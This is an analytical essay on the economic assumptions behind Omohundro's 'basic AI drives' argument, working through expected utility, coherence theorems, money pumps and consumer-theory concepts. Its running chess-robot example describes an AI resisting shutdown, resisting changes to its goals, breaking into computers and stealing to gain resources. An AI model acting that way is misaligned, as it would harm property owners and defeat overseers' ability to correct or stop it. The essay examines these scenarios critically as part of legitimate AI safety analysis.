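# The Economic Assumptions Behind the Basic AI Drives Argument

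## The 2008 argument and what it took from economics

The basic AI drives are tendencies that the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro expected in almost any sufficiently capable AI system, whatever goal its designers gave it. Such a system would try to keep itself running, protect its goal from changes, improve its own design and gather resources. Omohundro made the case in talks and papers in 2007 and 2008, and it became one of the early arguments in the field now called AI safety. Later writers usually call the idea "instrumental convergence".

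Omohundro derived these predictions from the economists' model of a rational agent. He argued that self-improving machines would come to fit the model, then worked out how such an agent would behave. He could not observe the kind of self-improving system he had in mind because nobody had yet built one. His predictions are therefore only as reliable as the model's assumptions. This matters most for the drive to acquire resources, which Omohundro, in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, called "the source of most of the scary scenarios".

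### The chess robot

Omohundro's recurring example is a chess-playing robot. He used it in March 2008 at an AI conference in Memphis, just after the roboticist Ron Arkin had ended a talk on military robots by suggesting that some listeners might wish he were discussing chess machines, which were meant as the harmless case. Omohundro replied that even a chess robot would be dangerous unless its designers took great care. Without that care, he said, it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, break into other computers to copy itself, and steal. His remarks appear in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), a transcript he revised and approved.

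This can happen without any malicious design. Suppose the robot's only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so actions that keep it plugged in score higher. Extra computing power would help it run its algorithms, and money would buy chess books and tutors. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) therefore describes the robot breaking into computers and robbing banks. The robot would also fight off a programmer who wanted it to play checkers too, because that would leave less time for chess. In the 2007 version, the machine eventually wants a spaceship because most resources are in space.

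Winning games is the robot's *final goal*, which it pursues for its own sake. Money, computing power and staying switched on are *instrumental goals*, which it pursues only because they help it win. If every tutor worked for free, the robot would have no use for tuition money. Omohundro claims that the instrumental goals depend very little on the final one. He told the Summit audience that money-seeking, peace-seeking and theorem-proving machines would all acquire much the same subgoals, with one proviso: "if its goals are improved by having more resources".

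### The texts

The Singularity Summit talk, given in San Francisco in September 2007, is the earliest of the texts. A longer accompanying paper, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, includes the mathematics in an appendix. Both list four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. Six weeks later Omohundro lectured at Stanford. *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (Omohundro, 2007) gives the plainest account of the economics and also discusses at length how programs trade memory for speed.

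*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which gave the argument its name, went online in November 2007 and came out in a conference volume in February 2008. It describes systems that model and improve themselves, turn their goals into explicit utility functions, guard those functions against tampering, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro calls these tendencies drives because they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and he chose the word to allow for exceptions.

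Two later texts restate the case, and both keep resource acquisition on the list of drives. *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good* (2012), Omohundro's chapter for a Springer volume on the technological singularity, considers machines with limited computing power and adds replication to the list. The 2013 text, an excerpt from a journal article, sorts the drives into self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement, and no longer has a heading for creativity.

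### Preferences, utility and resources

An agent *prefers* one outcome to another if it would choose the first when it could have either. A *utility function* represents an agent's preferences by assigning each outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. For the chess robot, the utility of a possible future could be the number of games it wins in that future.

Agents rarely know what their actions will lead to, so the model also gives them beliefs, in the form of probabilities. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of the utilities it might produce, each weighted by its probability:

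EU(action) = p₁ × U(outcome 1) + p₂ × U(outcome 2) + …

A rational agent, in the economists' sense, takes the action with the highest expected utility, observes what happens and updates its probabilities. Omohundro remarked at Stanford that this prescription is very simple in the abstract but quite hard to carry out.

An example with invented numbers shows how the rule leads to theft. Suppose the robot can stay on its own computer and win 10 games for certain, or break into a second machine. The break-in succeeds with probability 0.8, and the robot then wins 20 games. With probability 0.2, the owners notice and shut the robot down before it wins any. The expected utility of the break-in is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 0 = 16, against 10 for staying put, so the robot breaks in. If the chance of success were below one half, it would stay on its own computer. The calculation leaves out the harm to the owners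 because the utility function counts only games won.

Omohundro uses *resources* to mean the general means of action. The four he names are space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). Any computation or construction uses some of each. He adapted an old joke that programmers are devices for converting pizza into code, describing rational machines as devices for converting resources into expected utility.

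### The argument in steps

Laid out in order, the case for resource acquisition looks like this:

1. The system has a goal and takes the actions it judges most likely to achieve it.
2. As the system improves itself, it removes its own irrationalities until it acts as if it were maximizing expected utility.
3. More resources serve almost any goal better.
4. The system will therefore seek more resources, unless something counteracts the tendency.

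Premise 1 owes little to economics. It is close to the definition of an intelligent system that Omohundro gave in Memphis, where he added that he did not care whether engineers built such a system from neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. The premise still excludes a machine that pursues no goal.

Premise 2 draws heavily on economics. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out the theory of expected utility in 1944 for gambles with known odds, such as roulette. Leonard Savage in 1954, and Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann in 1963, extended it to cases like horse races, where people disagree about the odds. All of them began with axioms, conditions that they thought any rational agent would accept. Omohundro saw that a machine with a complicated history might not obey anybody's axioms, so he restated the result in terms of waste. In his version, an agent that breaks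 the axioms has a *vulnerability*, a pattern of preferences that makes it use up resources with no benefit by its own standards. He added a prediction that is not part of the theorem, that a machine able to rewrite itself will look for its vulnerabilities and repair them.

Premise 3 comes only partly from physics. If every action uses space, time, matter and energy, then an agent with none of these achieves nothing, and almost any goal requires some. That is hard to dispute, but physics does not support the stronger claim that almost any goal goes better with more resources.

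Omohundro takes the rest from the economics of production. In the Stanford lecture he asks his audience to picture a graph with program size on one axis and average running time on the other. A programmer can compress the code to save space, but the machine then loses time unpacking it. The programmer can also use more space to gain speed, for instance by storing the answers to common questions. At the extreme, a giant table holds every answer, and running the program means looking one up. Economists draw the same kind of curve for a factory to show the limit of what it can produce.

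From there Omohundro derives what he calls the Resource Balance Principle, a rule for dividing a fixed stock among a system's parts. Suppose two programs share 30 units of space, and with *s* units the first runs in 100/*s* seconds and the second in 400/*s*. An even split gives a total of about 33.3 seconds. Giving 10 units to the first and 20 to the second reduces the total to 30, and no other split does better, because at that point a little extra space would save the same amount of time in either program. Omohundro applies the rule to hearts and lungs, to computer memory, and to which concepts should have their own word. This is standard economic reasoning, and it supports the efficiency drive well. It doesn't support the acquisition drive, though, because it concerns how best to use the 30 units, not whether the system should acquire more.

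Premise 3 also does not follow from premise 2. The expected utility theorem requires an agent's choices to be consistent with one another but does not determine what the agent values, so premise 3 needs separate support.

Step 4 then applies the decision rule. If more resources raise expected utility, a maximizer will seek them whenever the gain outweighs what it must spend and risk to get them, as in the break-in. Omohundro allows that a system need not follow a drive if its goals give it an explicit reason not to, but it then forgoes the economic benefit.

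### Homo economicus

Economists call the agent in these models *Homo economicus*. In both of the 2007 talks, Omohundro called the name ironic because the model describes people rather badly, and behavioral economics studies what they do instead. He still expected the classical theory to be "a much better description of AI's than it is of people".

His reason is that a self-improving machine could look ahead and search its own design for weaknesses that nothing had yet exposed. Evolution, he argued, corrects irrational behavior only in situations that actually arise. Omohundro told the story of a bird that mistook its reflection in his family's car bumper for a rival, flew at it for hours, and came back every day for a month. If its ancestors had lived among shiny bumpers, natural selection would have corrected the habit.

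In a 2008 online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that its derivation rests on microeconomic theory, which is full of assumptions that may not apply to the machines in question. The computer scientist David Parkes said in an interview with Harvard's engineering school that a "Machina economicus" might fit the usual economic theories better than people do, but that he did not expect AI to be fully rational.

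The economist Robin Hanson wrote a reply that is more useful for sorting out Omohundro's assumptions. In *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, he answered the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had complained that economic models treat artificial agents as little black boxes much like humans. Hanson found this odd because critics usually say that the agents in economic models are not human enough. He wrote that, to a first approximation, economists can't tell whether their agents are AIs or people. Every tractable model makes false assumptions, he argued, and the important question in a given context is which of them would mislead us most.

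Hanson's list of economists' usual simplifications includes agents who make no mental mistakes and have "selfish material stable desires". Omohundro's argument that machines will resemble *Homo economicus* addresses the first assumption, which concerns consistency, rather than the second, which concerns what agents want. Self-improvement might well remove a machine's mistakes, but it is much less clear why this would make the machine want more matter and energy unless its goal already required them.

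The argument therefore depends mainly on premise 3, which Omohundro stated in different ways. At Stanford he said that "having more program size never hurts", and described the curve of running times as decreasing before correcting himself to "more accurately non-increasing", meaning that extra space may speed the program up or have no effect. But at the Summit he said that even systems whose goals have built-in limits are "always going to feel the pressure" to increase their resources.

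Premise 3 could mean that more resources are never worse for an agent, or that more are always better. The difference matters if the chess robot's goal changes slightly, so that its utility is 1 if it wins at least ten games and 0 otherwise. If the robot is already certain of ten wins, a second computer would do it no harm, since it could leave the machine switched off. But the computer would do it no good either, so the robot would have no reason to break in.

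## What coherent preferences do and do not imply

A chess robot that wants only ten wins is just as rational, in the economists' sense, as one that wants to win as many games as it can. Both rank outcomes consistently and act on the ranking. The theory treats them alike because von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms restrict how an agent's preferences fit together but leave open what the agent prefers.

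### The axioms and the theorem

The axioms concern preferences among *lotteries*. A lottery gives each of several outcomes a probability, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with one prize. The expression pA + (1−p)C stands for a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. A ≻ B means that the agent strictly prefers A to B, and A ≽ B means that it likes A at least as much as B. If A ≽ B and B ≽ A both hold, the agent is indifferent. An agent is *coherent* if its preferences meet four conditions:

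- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries, so that A ≽ B, or B ≽ A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one does not change their order. If A ≻ B, then pA + (1−p)C ≻ pB + (1−p)C for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, then there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1−p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1−q)C.

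Independence means that a robot that prefers ten wins to eight must also prefer a coin toss between ten wins and none to a coin toss between eight wins and none. Continuity means that if the robot prefers twenty wins to ten and ten to none, it will give up ten certain wins for a gamble between twenty and none if the chance of twenty is high enough, and keep the ten if the chance is low enough. A robot that values each win equally switches at a chance of one half, as in the break-in.

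The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function u represents them, meaning that X ≽ Y exactly when X's expected utility is at least Y's.

One can prove this by constructing the utility function. The best available outcome gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. For any outcome in between, the agent is indifferent between having it for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with some probability and the worst otherwise. That probability is the intermediate outcome's utility. For example, if twenty wins is the best outcome, no wins is the worst, and the robot is indifferent between ten certain wins and an even chance of twenty or none, then ten wins has a utility of 0.5.

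Suppose the robot now faces a lottery with a 0.6 chance of ten wins and a 0.4 chance of twenty. By independence, it will not mind swapping the ten wins for the even gamble. Its overall chance of twenty wins is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7, which is also the expected utility of the lottery. Every lottery can be reduced to a chance of the best outcome in this way, and the agent prefers a higher chance to a lower one, so it ranks lotteries by expected utility.

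The utility function is unique except for its zero point and unit. If u represents the agent's preferences, so does a × u + b for any positive a and any b. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way. They assign different numbers to the same temperature, but a rise that is twice as large as another on one scale is also twice as large on the other. A utility of 20 therefore means nothing by itself. Nor does the lack of a largest number imply that the agent can always find a better outcome. In Savage's version of the theory, utility must even have an upper bound.

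### Three agents and their energy

The converse of the theorem also holds. If an agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of any function of outcomes, however odd, its preferences satisfy all four axioms.

In this example, three agents each start with 10 units of energy, and x is the amount an agent ends up with. One agent wants as much energy as possible, one wants exactly 10 units, and one wants as little as possible. Each can keep what it has, accept a coin toss that leaves it with either 20 units or 4, or give everything away. The table shows the expected utility of each option.

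| What the agent wants | Utility | Keep 10 | Coin toss | Give all away | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much as possible | x | 10 | 12 | 0 | Coin toss |
| Exactly ten units | −\|x − 10\| | 0 | −8 | −10 | Keep 10 |
| As little as possible | −x | −10 | −12 | 0 | Give all away |

All three agents are coherent, but only one tries to get more energy. Someone who knew only that an agent satisfied the axioms could not tell which of the three it was.

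Writers on the AI drives have noticed agents like the one that gives its energy away. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists the goal of using as few resources as possible under "pathological cases". In his 2012 chapter, Omohundro described agents who want to use up their resources as "perverse" and set them aside as irrelevant to practical technology. He may well be right that few engineers would build one, but that is a prediction about which goals people will give their machines. He needs it because the axioms do not exclude such agents. The agent that wants exactly ten units is harder to dismiss, since people often set machines tasks with a definite end.

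### Omohundro's circular driver

Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, tried to derive the theorem from the absence of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. His main example at the Singularity Summit was an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. No utility function fits these preferences, because Palo Alto's utility would have to be higher than itself. Omohundro observed that such an agent would drive in circles, wasting time and energy.

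Some invented figures make the cost visible. Suppose the agent starts in Palo Alto with 30 litres of fuel and each trip burns 2 litres. Its journey runs as follows:

(Palo Alto, 30) → (San Francisco, 28) → (Berkeley, 26) → (Palo Alto, 24)

The agent makes each trip willingly if it likes the next city enough to use 2 litres of fuel getting there. After three trips, it is back where it started with 6 litres less. If nothing stops it, its tank will be empty after five rounds.

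Economists and philosophers usually include a person who collects the payments in the story, and they call the victim a *money pump*. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) retells an early version from 1955. A new professor can have a high rank with low pay, a middling rank with middling pay, or a low rank with high pay, and has circular preferences among the contracts. The dean charges $20 for each swap. After three swaps, the professor has the original contract, is $60 poorer, and would pay to swap again.

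An agent that looks ahead can escape the standard money pump. Suppose the driver knows that it can make at most three trips. From Berkeley it would go on to Palo Alto, so driving to Berkeley would leave it in Palo Alto with 24 litres. It would rather be in San Francisco with 28, so it stops there after a single trip that it wanted to make. Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats the standard money pump but constructs other sequences of offers that work against agents who look ahead.

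Ruling out circular preferences is also not enough to prove the theorem. An agent might be indifferent between Palo Alto and San Francisco, and between San Francisco and Berkeley, yet prefer Berkeley to Palo Alto. Its strict preferences don't form a circle, but they violate transitivity when combined with its indifferences. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley criticized Omohundro's mathematics for missing this difference. Omohundro also overlooked continuity and completeness, which an agent violates if it has no settled comparison between some options.

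The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied in the comments that one can prove a theorem that an agent has no circular preferences if it cannot be money-pumped, and that a summary in ordinary English never lists every assumption. But he agreed that the full result needs complete preferences. He added that one cannot argue for AI risk from coherence theorems alone, because one must also argue that the AI will have goals.

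### Whether the lost fuel is a loss

Even if all the money pumps work, the driver who comes home with 24 litres instead of 30 is not necessarily vulnerable. By Omohundro's definition, an agent is vulnerable only if it gets no compensating benefit "according to its own values". The missing 6 litres are a loss by the driver's own values only if the driver prefers being in Palo Alto with 30 litres to being there with 24, and circular preferences among cities do not settle that.

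The round trip is wasteful only for an agent that values the fuel it burns. A driver whose plans will never require more than 10 litres loses nothing by its own standards when the first round takes its tank from 30 litres to 24, because it can still do everything it wanted to do. A driver that preferred an emptier tank would be better off.

The argument from vulnerability therefore cannot show that coherent agents value resources, because it assumes that they do. Gustafsson similarly notes in a footnote that freely losing money is not irrational if you don't prefer having more of it. His remedy is to have the agent lose whatever it does care about, which repairs the money pump as an argument for coherence. If the driver with fuel to spare cares about chess, an exploiter could take chess games from it. But its reaction to that loss would not be evidence about whether it wants more fuel.

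Omohundro stated this assumption openly at the Summit. He told his audience that more resources help with almost any goal before defining a vulnerability as something that wastes them. His case for premise 2, that machines will become coherent, therefore already relies on some version of premise 3, that more resources serve almost any goal better. The two premises looked independent in the steps set out earlier, where premise 2 came first. Anyone who doubts that a particular machine values extra resources has a reason to doubt that waste will push it toward coherence.

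The example also assumes that the agent cares about cities and fuel and not about journeys. If it enjoys the drive, the circle may not be wasteful. In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace imagines someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. An airline would be wrong to boast that it had pumped money out of this customer, who wanted to visit Paris for a while and then go home. If an agent can care about whole histories, and not just about where it is now, almost any apparent circle could be exactly what it wanted. Economists face the same difficulty, and they get testable predictions partly by assuming that people always want more of something.

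### Waste that nobody can undo

A good reply on Omohundro's behalf draws on physics. He noted in 2012 that time and free energy are used up irreversibly. The driver cannot recover the fuel it burns or an afternoon it spends on the road. It may not miss the first 6 litres, but if it keeps circling, it will eventually run short.

The driver that needs only 10 litres has 24 litres after one round, 18 after two and 12 after three, so it can still carry out its plans. A fourth round would leave it with 6 litres, which is too little. So even an agent with modest needs has a reason to stop circling at some point. The same goes for time, if the agent has a deadline.

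This covers a great many goals, because almost anything an agent might still want to do takes energy and time. Selection also plays a part, since an agent that uses fuel carelessly will soon run out, and the agents that last long enough to matter will mostly be ones that avoid ruinous waste. Anyone predicting how powerful machines will behave can reasonably ignore the rest.

The reply is weaker where the waste never threatens the goal. A driver whose solar panels supply 6 litres' worth of energy every day could make one round a day for as long as the panels last. It would use up energy irreversibly, but it would always have enough for its other plans. An agent that has finished its task for good and wants nothing else has no further use for energy. The driver with the 30-litre tank could adopt a rule of stopping after three rounds instead of repairing its preferences.

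Even where the reply succeeds, it supports only part of what Omohundro needs. It gives the driver a reason to keep at least 10 litres in stock, but if the driver knows that 10 litres is enough, it gives no reason to increase the stock from 30 litres to 60. The drive to acquire resources requires an agent to want ever more, which does not follow from wanting to avoid running out.

### When coherence is worth the trouble

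Omohundro said that a self-improving AI would have an incentive to eliminate all its inconsistencies, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

That condition could exclude a lot. Suppose a repair would take 5 units of computing time, and that without it the machine runs a 1% risk of losing 100 units, an expected loss of 1 unit. A machine that maximizes expected utility and cares only about computing time would leave the flaw alone.

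In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) reached a similar conclusion about inconsistent beliefs. An agent might assign a probability of 0.6 both to rain tomorrow and to dry weather. It would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Whatever the weather, the agent spends $1.20 and gets back $1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*.

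Bostrom denied that this gives agents any strong general reason to remove all their incoherence. An agent that expects to meet no clever bookmakers, or that refuses to bet, has little to lose from incoherence and may save effort by tolerating it. His remark concerns probabilities, but the same reasoning applies to the driver's preferences. If the road to Berkeley is closed for good, the driver loses nothing by having inconsistent preferences about Berkeley.

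In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales examined the argument that advanced AI will act as if it maximized expected utility because it would otherwise be open to exploitation. He argued that this reasoning fails in several places.

One problem is that no money pump supports continuity. Suppose an agent would never accept any risk of a particular disaster, however small. Bales pointed out that it would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk, and the same penny to avoid a risk of one in a million or one in a trillion. Each penny removes a risk, so the agent isn't trapped in a guaranteed loss, though its choices may look foolish. Gustafsson, who defends all four axioms, also found only an approximate money pump for continuity.

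Bales then weighed the benefits of coherence against its drawbacks. Protection from a hypothetical swindler is worth nothing. Real swindlers also have other methods, such as lies and threats, that work even on perfectly coherent victims. The effort of making a machine's preferences consistent could instead go into something more useful, such as a better understanding of finance. Maximizing expected utility exactly is also computationally intractable for a machine if its model of the world is very detailed.

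A machine with circular preferences faces another problem when it designs its own successor. To break the circle, it must leave out one of its preferences. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and gives the successor a preference for A over C instead. The successor will pay to swap C for A, which is a change for the worse under the original machine's preferences. So the machine may have reasons not to make the repair that Omohundro predicted.

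Bales added an example from business. Company boards often decide by majority vote, and majority preferences can be circular even when each member's preferences are consistent. Alice and Bob may prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol may prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice may prefer Z to X. Companies keep voting this way despite fierce competition, so either the inconsistency does them little harm or majority voting has advantages that make up for it. The comparison is suggestive at best, since a board cannot rewrite its members' minds, but it counts against the idea that competition must remove every inconsistency.

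Bales's conclusion is compatible with part of Omohundro's prediction. The threat of exploitation may still push advanced AI closer to maximizing expected utility, especially in situations that it meets often or where exploitation is a serious danger. That would probably be enough for Omohundro's argument about resource acquisition, since a machine does not need perfectly consistent preferences to want more computers.

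Even if an AI did maximize expected utility, nobody could predict its behavior from that alone, which is a more serious problem for the resource argument. Bales described a trader who swaps an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. One can see this trader as a perfect maximizer who most wants a banana at one moment, a carrot at the next and an apple after that. Predicting behavior also requires an assumption about the utility function. Bales suggested that a machine would seek resources if its goals extended over long periods and large areas and were hard to satiate. His example was a machine that gains one unit of utility for every game of chess it wins, with no limit on the number of games.

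## Free disposal, monotone preferences and non-satiation

Economists have exact terms for being hard to satiate, as Bales's chess player is, and for several weaker properties that sound similar. The terms come from consumer theory, which studies how a shopper with a limited budget chooses among goods. In his 2012 chapter, Omohundro recommends a graduate textbook that covers it, *Microeconomic Theory* (1995) by Andreu Mas-Colell, Michael Whinston and Jerry Green, and many university courses use its definitions.

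### Three ways for more to be better

In consumer theory, preferences rank *bundles*, each of which lists a quantity of each good. For example, (3, 5) might stand for 3 computers and 5 units of energy. What counts as a good depends on the problem. Levin and Milgrom (2004) write in *Consumer Theory* that it "lies in the eye of the modeler", and their examples range from a particular grade of winter wheat in Chicago to food in general. For the chess robot, the goods could be wins, hours of tutoring or anything else it might have preferences over.

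Oyama (2025), in *Classical Demand Theory*, distinguishes three conditions:

- Preferences are *weakly monotone* if a bundle with at least as much of every good is never worse.
- Preferences are *monotone* if a bundle with more of every good is strictly better.
- Preferences are *strictly monotone* if more of even one good, with no less of any other, is strictly better.

A machine's preferences can be monotone without being strictly monotone. For example, its utility might be the number of programs it can run at once, where each program needs one computer and one unit of energy. With three computers and three units of energy, it can run three programs. A fourth computer is useless without more energy, but a fourth computer and a fourth unit of energy together let it run another program.

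An agent that is indifferent among all bundles satisfies weak monotonicity, because it ranks no bundle below any other. So weak monotonicity alone does not give an agent a reason to do anything.

Some ordinary preferences fail all three conditions. Suppose a robot's utility is u = x₁ − x₂, where x₁ is the number of games it wins and x₂ is the hours of fan noise it makes. Moving from (1, 1) to (2, 5) gives it more of both but lowers its utility from 0 to −3.

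### Satiation, global and local

*Technical Results on Regular Preferences and Demand* (Border, 2019) defines a *satiation point*, also called a bliss point, as a bundle that the agent likes at least as much as every other bundle. Preferences are *globally non-satiated* if there is no such bundle, so that for every bundle the agent prefers some other one. The preferred bundle may be far from the original.

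Preferences are *locally* non-satiated if, for every bundle x and every distance ε > 0, however small, there is a bundle within ε of x that the agent strictly prefers to x. *Properties of Preferences*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin, gives a quick test: the utility function must have no local maximum, meaning no point where everything nearby is equally good or worse.

The preferences of the robot that dislikes noise satisfy local non-satiation. If we treat wins as divisible, the robot would always prefer slightly more wins with the same amount of noise. Local non-satiation therefore requires only that some small change is always an improvement, not that every good is desirable. The agent from the earlier table that wants as little energy as possible doesn't meet this condition. It prefers slightly less energy whenever it has any, but when it has none, no change would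 be an improvement.

Three more utility functions, each with a single good x, show how the notions come apart.

Let u = floor(x), the number of complete units in x, so that 3.2 units give a utility of 3. This suits a robot that gets no credit for unfinished games. The robot has no satiation point because it always prefers another complete unit. But if it has 3.2 units, no amount within 0.1 of that is better, so its preferences are globally but not locally non-satiated. Levin and Milgrom suggest treating cars, which people buy whole, the same way, with utility depending only on the integer part of the number bought.

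With u = min(x, 10), utility rises up to 10 units and then stays flat, so every amount from 10 upwards is a satiation point. The preferences are still weakly monotone, since 1,000 units are no worse than 10.

The third function, u = −(x − 10)², describes an agent that wants exactly 10 units. It has a single satiation point, at 10, and its preferences are not even weakly monotone, because 20 units give it a utility of −100 while 10 units give it 0.

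Monotone preferences are always locally non-satiated, because adding a tiny amount of every good produces a nearby bundle that is better. The robot that dislikes noise shows that the converse is false. However, weak monotonicity and local non-satiation together do imply monotonicity. The textbook leaves the proof as an exercise, which also appears in a separate set of lecture notes titled *Classical Demand Theory*. It takes only a few lines:

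1. Let y contain more of every good than x.
2. By local non-satiation, the agent strictly prefers some bundle z to x, and z can be as close to x as one likes. Choose it close enough that y still contains at least as much of every good as z.
3. By weak monotonicity, y is at least as good as z.
4. Since z is strictly better than x, so is y.

What separates the two readings of premise 3, that more is never worse and that more is always better, is therefore local non-satiation.

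Border proves that an agent has a best bundle in any closed and bounded set, provided that its preferences do not drop suddenly at the limit of a sequence of bundles. If a machine can only ever reach a finite amount of matter and energy, then even Bales's chess player has a satiation point in practice, which is the largest number of wins it could get from everything within reach. Economists usually avoid the issue by letting quantities grow without limit. Knowing that the machine has a satiation point would do little to reassure anyone worried about it unless they also knew where that point lies.

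### Free disposal

*Free disposal* means that an agent can leave unwanted things unused, or get rid of them, without using up other resources. It is an assumption about what the agent can do, while monotonicity and satiation describe what it prefers.

The formal definition of free disposal comes from production theory. Oyama (2016), in *Producer Theory*, writes a production plan as a list of numbers, negative for inputs and positive for outputs. A plan that turns 5 units of steel into 10 paperclips is (−5, 10). Free disposal means that if a plan is feasible, so is any plan whose entries are each no larger. A factory that can carry out (−5, 10) can also carry out (−7, 10), which scraps 2 units of steel, or (−5, 8), which throws away 2 paperclips.

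*Free Disposal* (Bergstrom, 2018) introduces the idea with a scene from *Through the Looking-Glass*, set in a shop without free disposal. The Sheep sells one egg for fivepence farthing and two for twopence, but anyone who buys two must eat both. Alice buys one because she thinks they might not be nice. With free disposal, she could have bought two, left one on her plate and saved threepence farthing.

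Bergstrom uses free disposal to explain when economists can ignore negative prices. A person who dislikes a good might have to be paid to take it. But the good's price in a competitive equilibrium cannot be negative if some firm can get rid of any amount of it at no cost, or if some consumer who still wants other things finds it harmless.

Free disposal also makes a surplus harmless to an agent that would hate having to use it. The agent that wants exactly ten units and receives twenty can throw ten away, and its utility is 0 instead of −100. Border gives the general construction, which he calls the *monotonic hull* of a utility function. The hull assigns to each bundle the best utility that the agent could get from that bundle after discarding any part of it:

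hull(x) = max u(y), taken over all y between 0 and x

In his example, an agent's utility from x units of one good and y units of another is y − (1 − x)². The bundle (3, 5) gives it a utility of 5 − 4 = 1. If it discards two units of the first good, it has (1, 5), which gives it a utility of 5, so the hull assigns 5 to the original bundle.

Border also proves that, at any positive prices, locally non-satiated agents of this kind buy exactly what an agent with the hull as its utility function would buy, again provided that their preferences don't drop suddenly in the limit. Someone who saw only an agent's purchases could not tell whether it disliked a surplus or simply had no use for one.

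### What resources are worth to an agent

The chess robot's utility function ranks outcomes, such as numbers of wins, and energy is only a means to them. The resource argument is therefore about a second function, which one has to derive from the first. The *value of resources*, v(r), is the best utility that the agent can reach with a stock of r:

v(r) = max u(x), subject to p·x ≤ r

Here x is a plan, p lists the price of each good, and p·x is the plan's total cost. Economists call v the *indirect utility function* and usually measure r in money. For a machine, the prices could be amounts of a physical resource, such as energy. If each win uses 2 units of energy and the robot wants ten wins, then v(r) = min(r/2, 10), which stops rising when r reaches 20. Levin and Milgrom list the assumptions behind this setup, including that the agent knows the prices, cannot influence them, and pays the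 same for every unit.

Two results connect v to the earlier definitions.

**v never falls as r grows.** Let r′ be larger than r. Any plan that needs no more than r also needs no more than r′, so with r′ the agent can still carry out the best plan it had with r. Therefore v(r′) ≥ v(r).

The proof makes no assumption about what the agent likes. It works for the agent that wants exactly ten units and for the one that wants as little as possible. It requires only free disposal, which enters through the ≤ in the budget. With an equals sign instead, the agent would have to use up everything it had, as in the Sheep's shop, and at a price of one the agent that wants exactly ten would have v(20) = −100. In 2012, Omohundro also gave free disposal as his reason for expecting that extra resources would do a machine no harm.

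**v(r) strictly increases with r if preferences are locally non-satiated, utility is continuous and all prices are positive.** Let x* be a best plan the agent can afford with r, and let r′ be larger than r. Since x* costs at most r, it costs less than r′, and so does every plan close enough to x*. By local non-satiation, the agent strictly prefers one of those nearby plans to x*. It can afford that plan with r′, so v(r′) > v(r).

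For example, if two goods cost 3 and 4 per unit, shifting a plan by a distance d changes its cost by at most 5d, because √(3² + 4²) = 5. One extra unit of resources is therefore enough to buy any plan within 0.2 of the old one, and local non-satiation guarantees that at least one of these plans is an improvement.

The assumptions of continuity and positive prices ensure that a best plan exists. The lecture notes *Classical Demand Theory* describe an agent whose utility equals the amount it spends, unless it spends everything, in which case its utility is zero. This agent has no best plan because it can always do better by spending part of what is left. A price of zero causes a similar problem, because an agent that wants the free good can always take more of it.

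The second proof also shows why a locally non-satiated agent spends all of r, a result economists call Walras's law. If it spent less, a slightly different plan would be better and still affordable, so the original plan was not its best. Spending in this model includes buying whatever the agent will need later, so a machine that stockpiles energy for next year's games still satisfies the law.

Local non-satiation is sufficient for v to keep rising, but not necessary. For example, a robot's utility could be the larger of two numbers, the games it wins and one hundredth of the books it reads, counting at most ten books. If it has read twenty books and won no games, no small change raises its utility, so its preferences are not locally non-satiated. But the robot would never choose that combination. If each good has a price of one, it spends everything on games, and v(r) = r.

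If preferences are only globally non-satiated, v can have flat stretches, but none lasts forever. For example, the robot that gets no credit for unfinished games has v(3) = 3, v(3.9) = 3 and v(4) = 4, at a price of one. An agent with no satiation point always prefers some outcome to the best one it can now afford. That outcome has a finite price, so a large enough increase in r will pay for it. If the agent does have a satiation point, v stays flat once r covers the cost of reaching it. Whether an agent ever stops benefiting from more resources therefore depends only on whether it has a satiation point.

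The next table gives the value of resources for several utility functions when each unit of x requires one unit of resources and the agent can discard any surplus. The logarithm is natural.

| Utility of outcome | v(5) | v(10) | v(20) | v(1000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −(x − 10)² | −25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| min(x, 10) | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 − e^(−x/10) | 0.393 | 0.632 | 0.865 | just under 1 |
| log x | 1.61 | 2.30 | 3.00 | 6.91 |
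| x | 5 | 10 | 20 | 1000 |

Utilities can be compared only within a row, since each utility function has its own arbitrary zero and unit. The agent that wants exactly ten units and the agent that wants at least ten both stop gaining at ten. Having to use twenty would make only the first agent worse off than using ten, but free disposal lets it discard the excess.

The last three agents are locally non-satiated, so each gains something from every increase, though the gain can be very small. For the agent with utility 1 − e^(−x/10), going from 20 units to 1,000 adds about 0.135, which is less than the 0.239 it gains by going from 5 to 10. Its utility never exceeds 1, so an agent can have bounded utility and still always want more.

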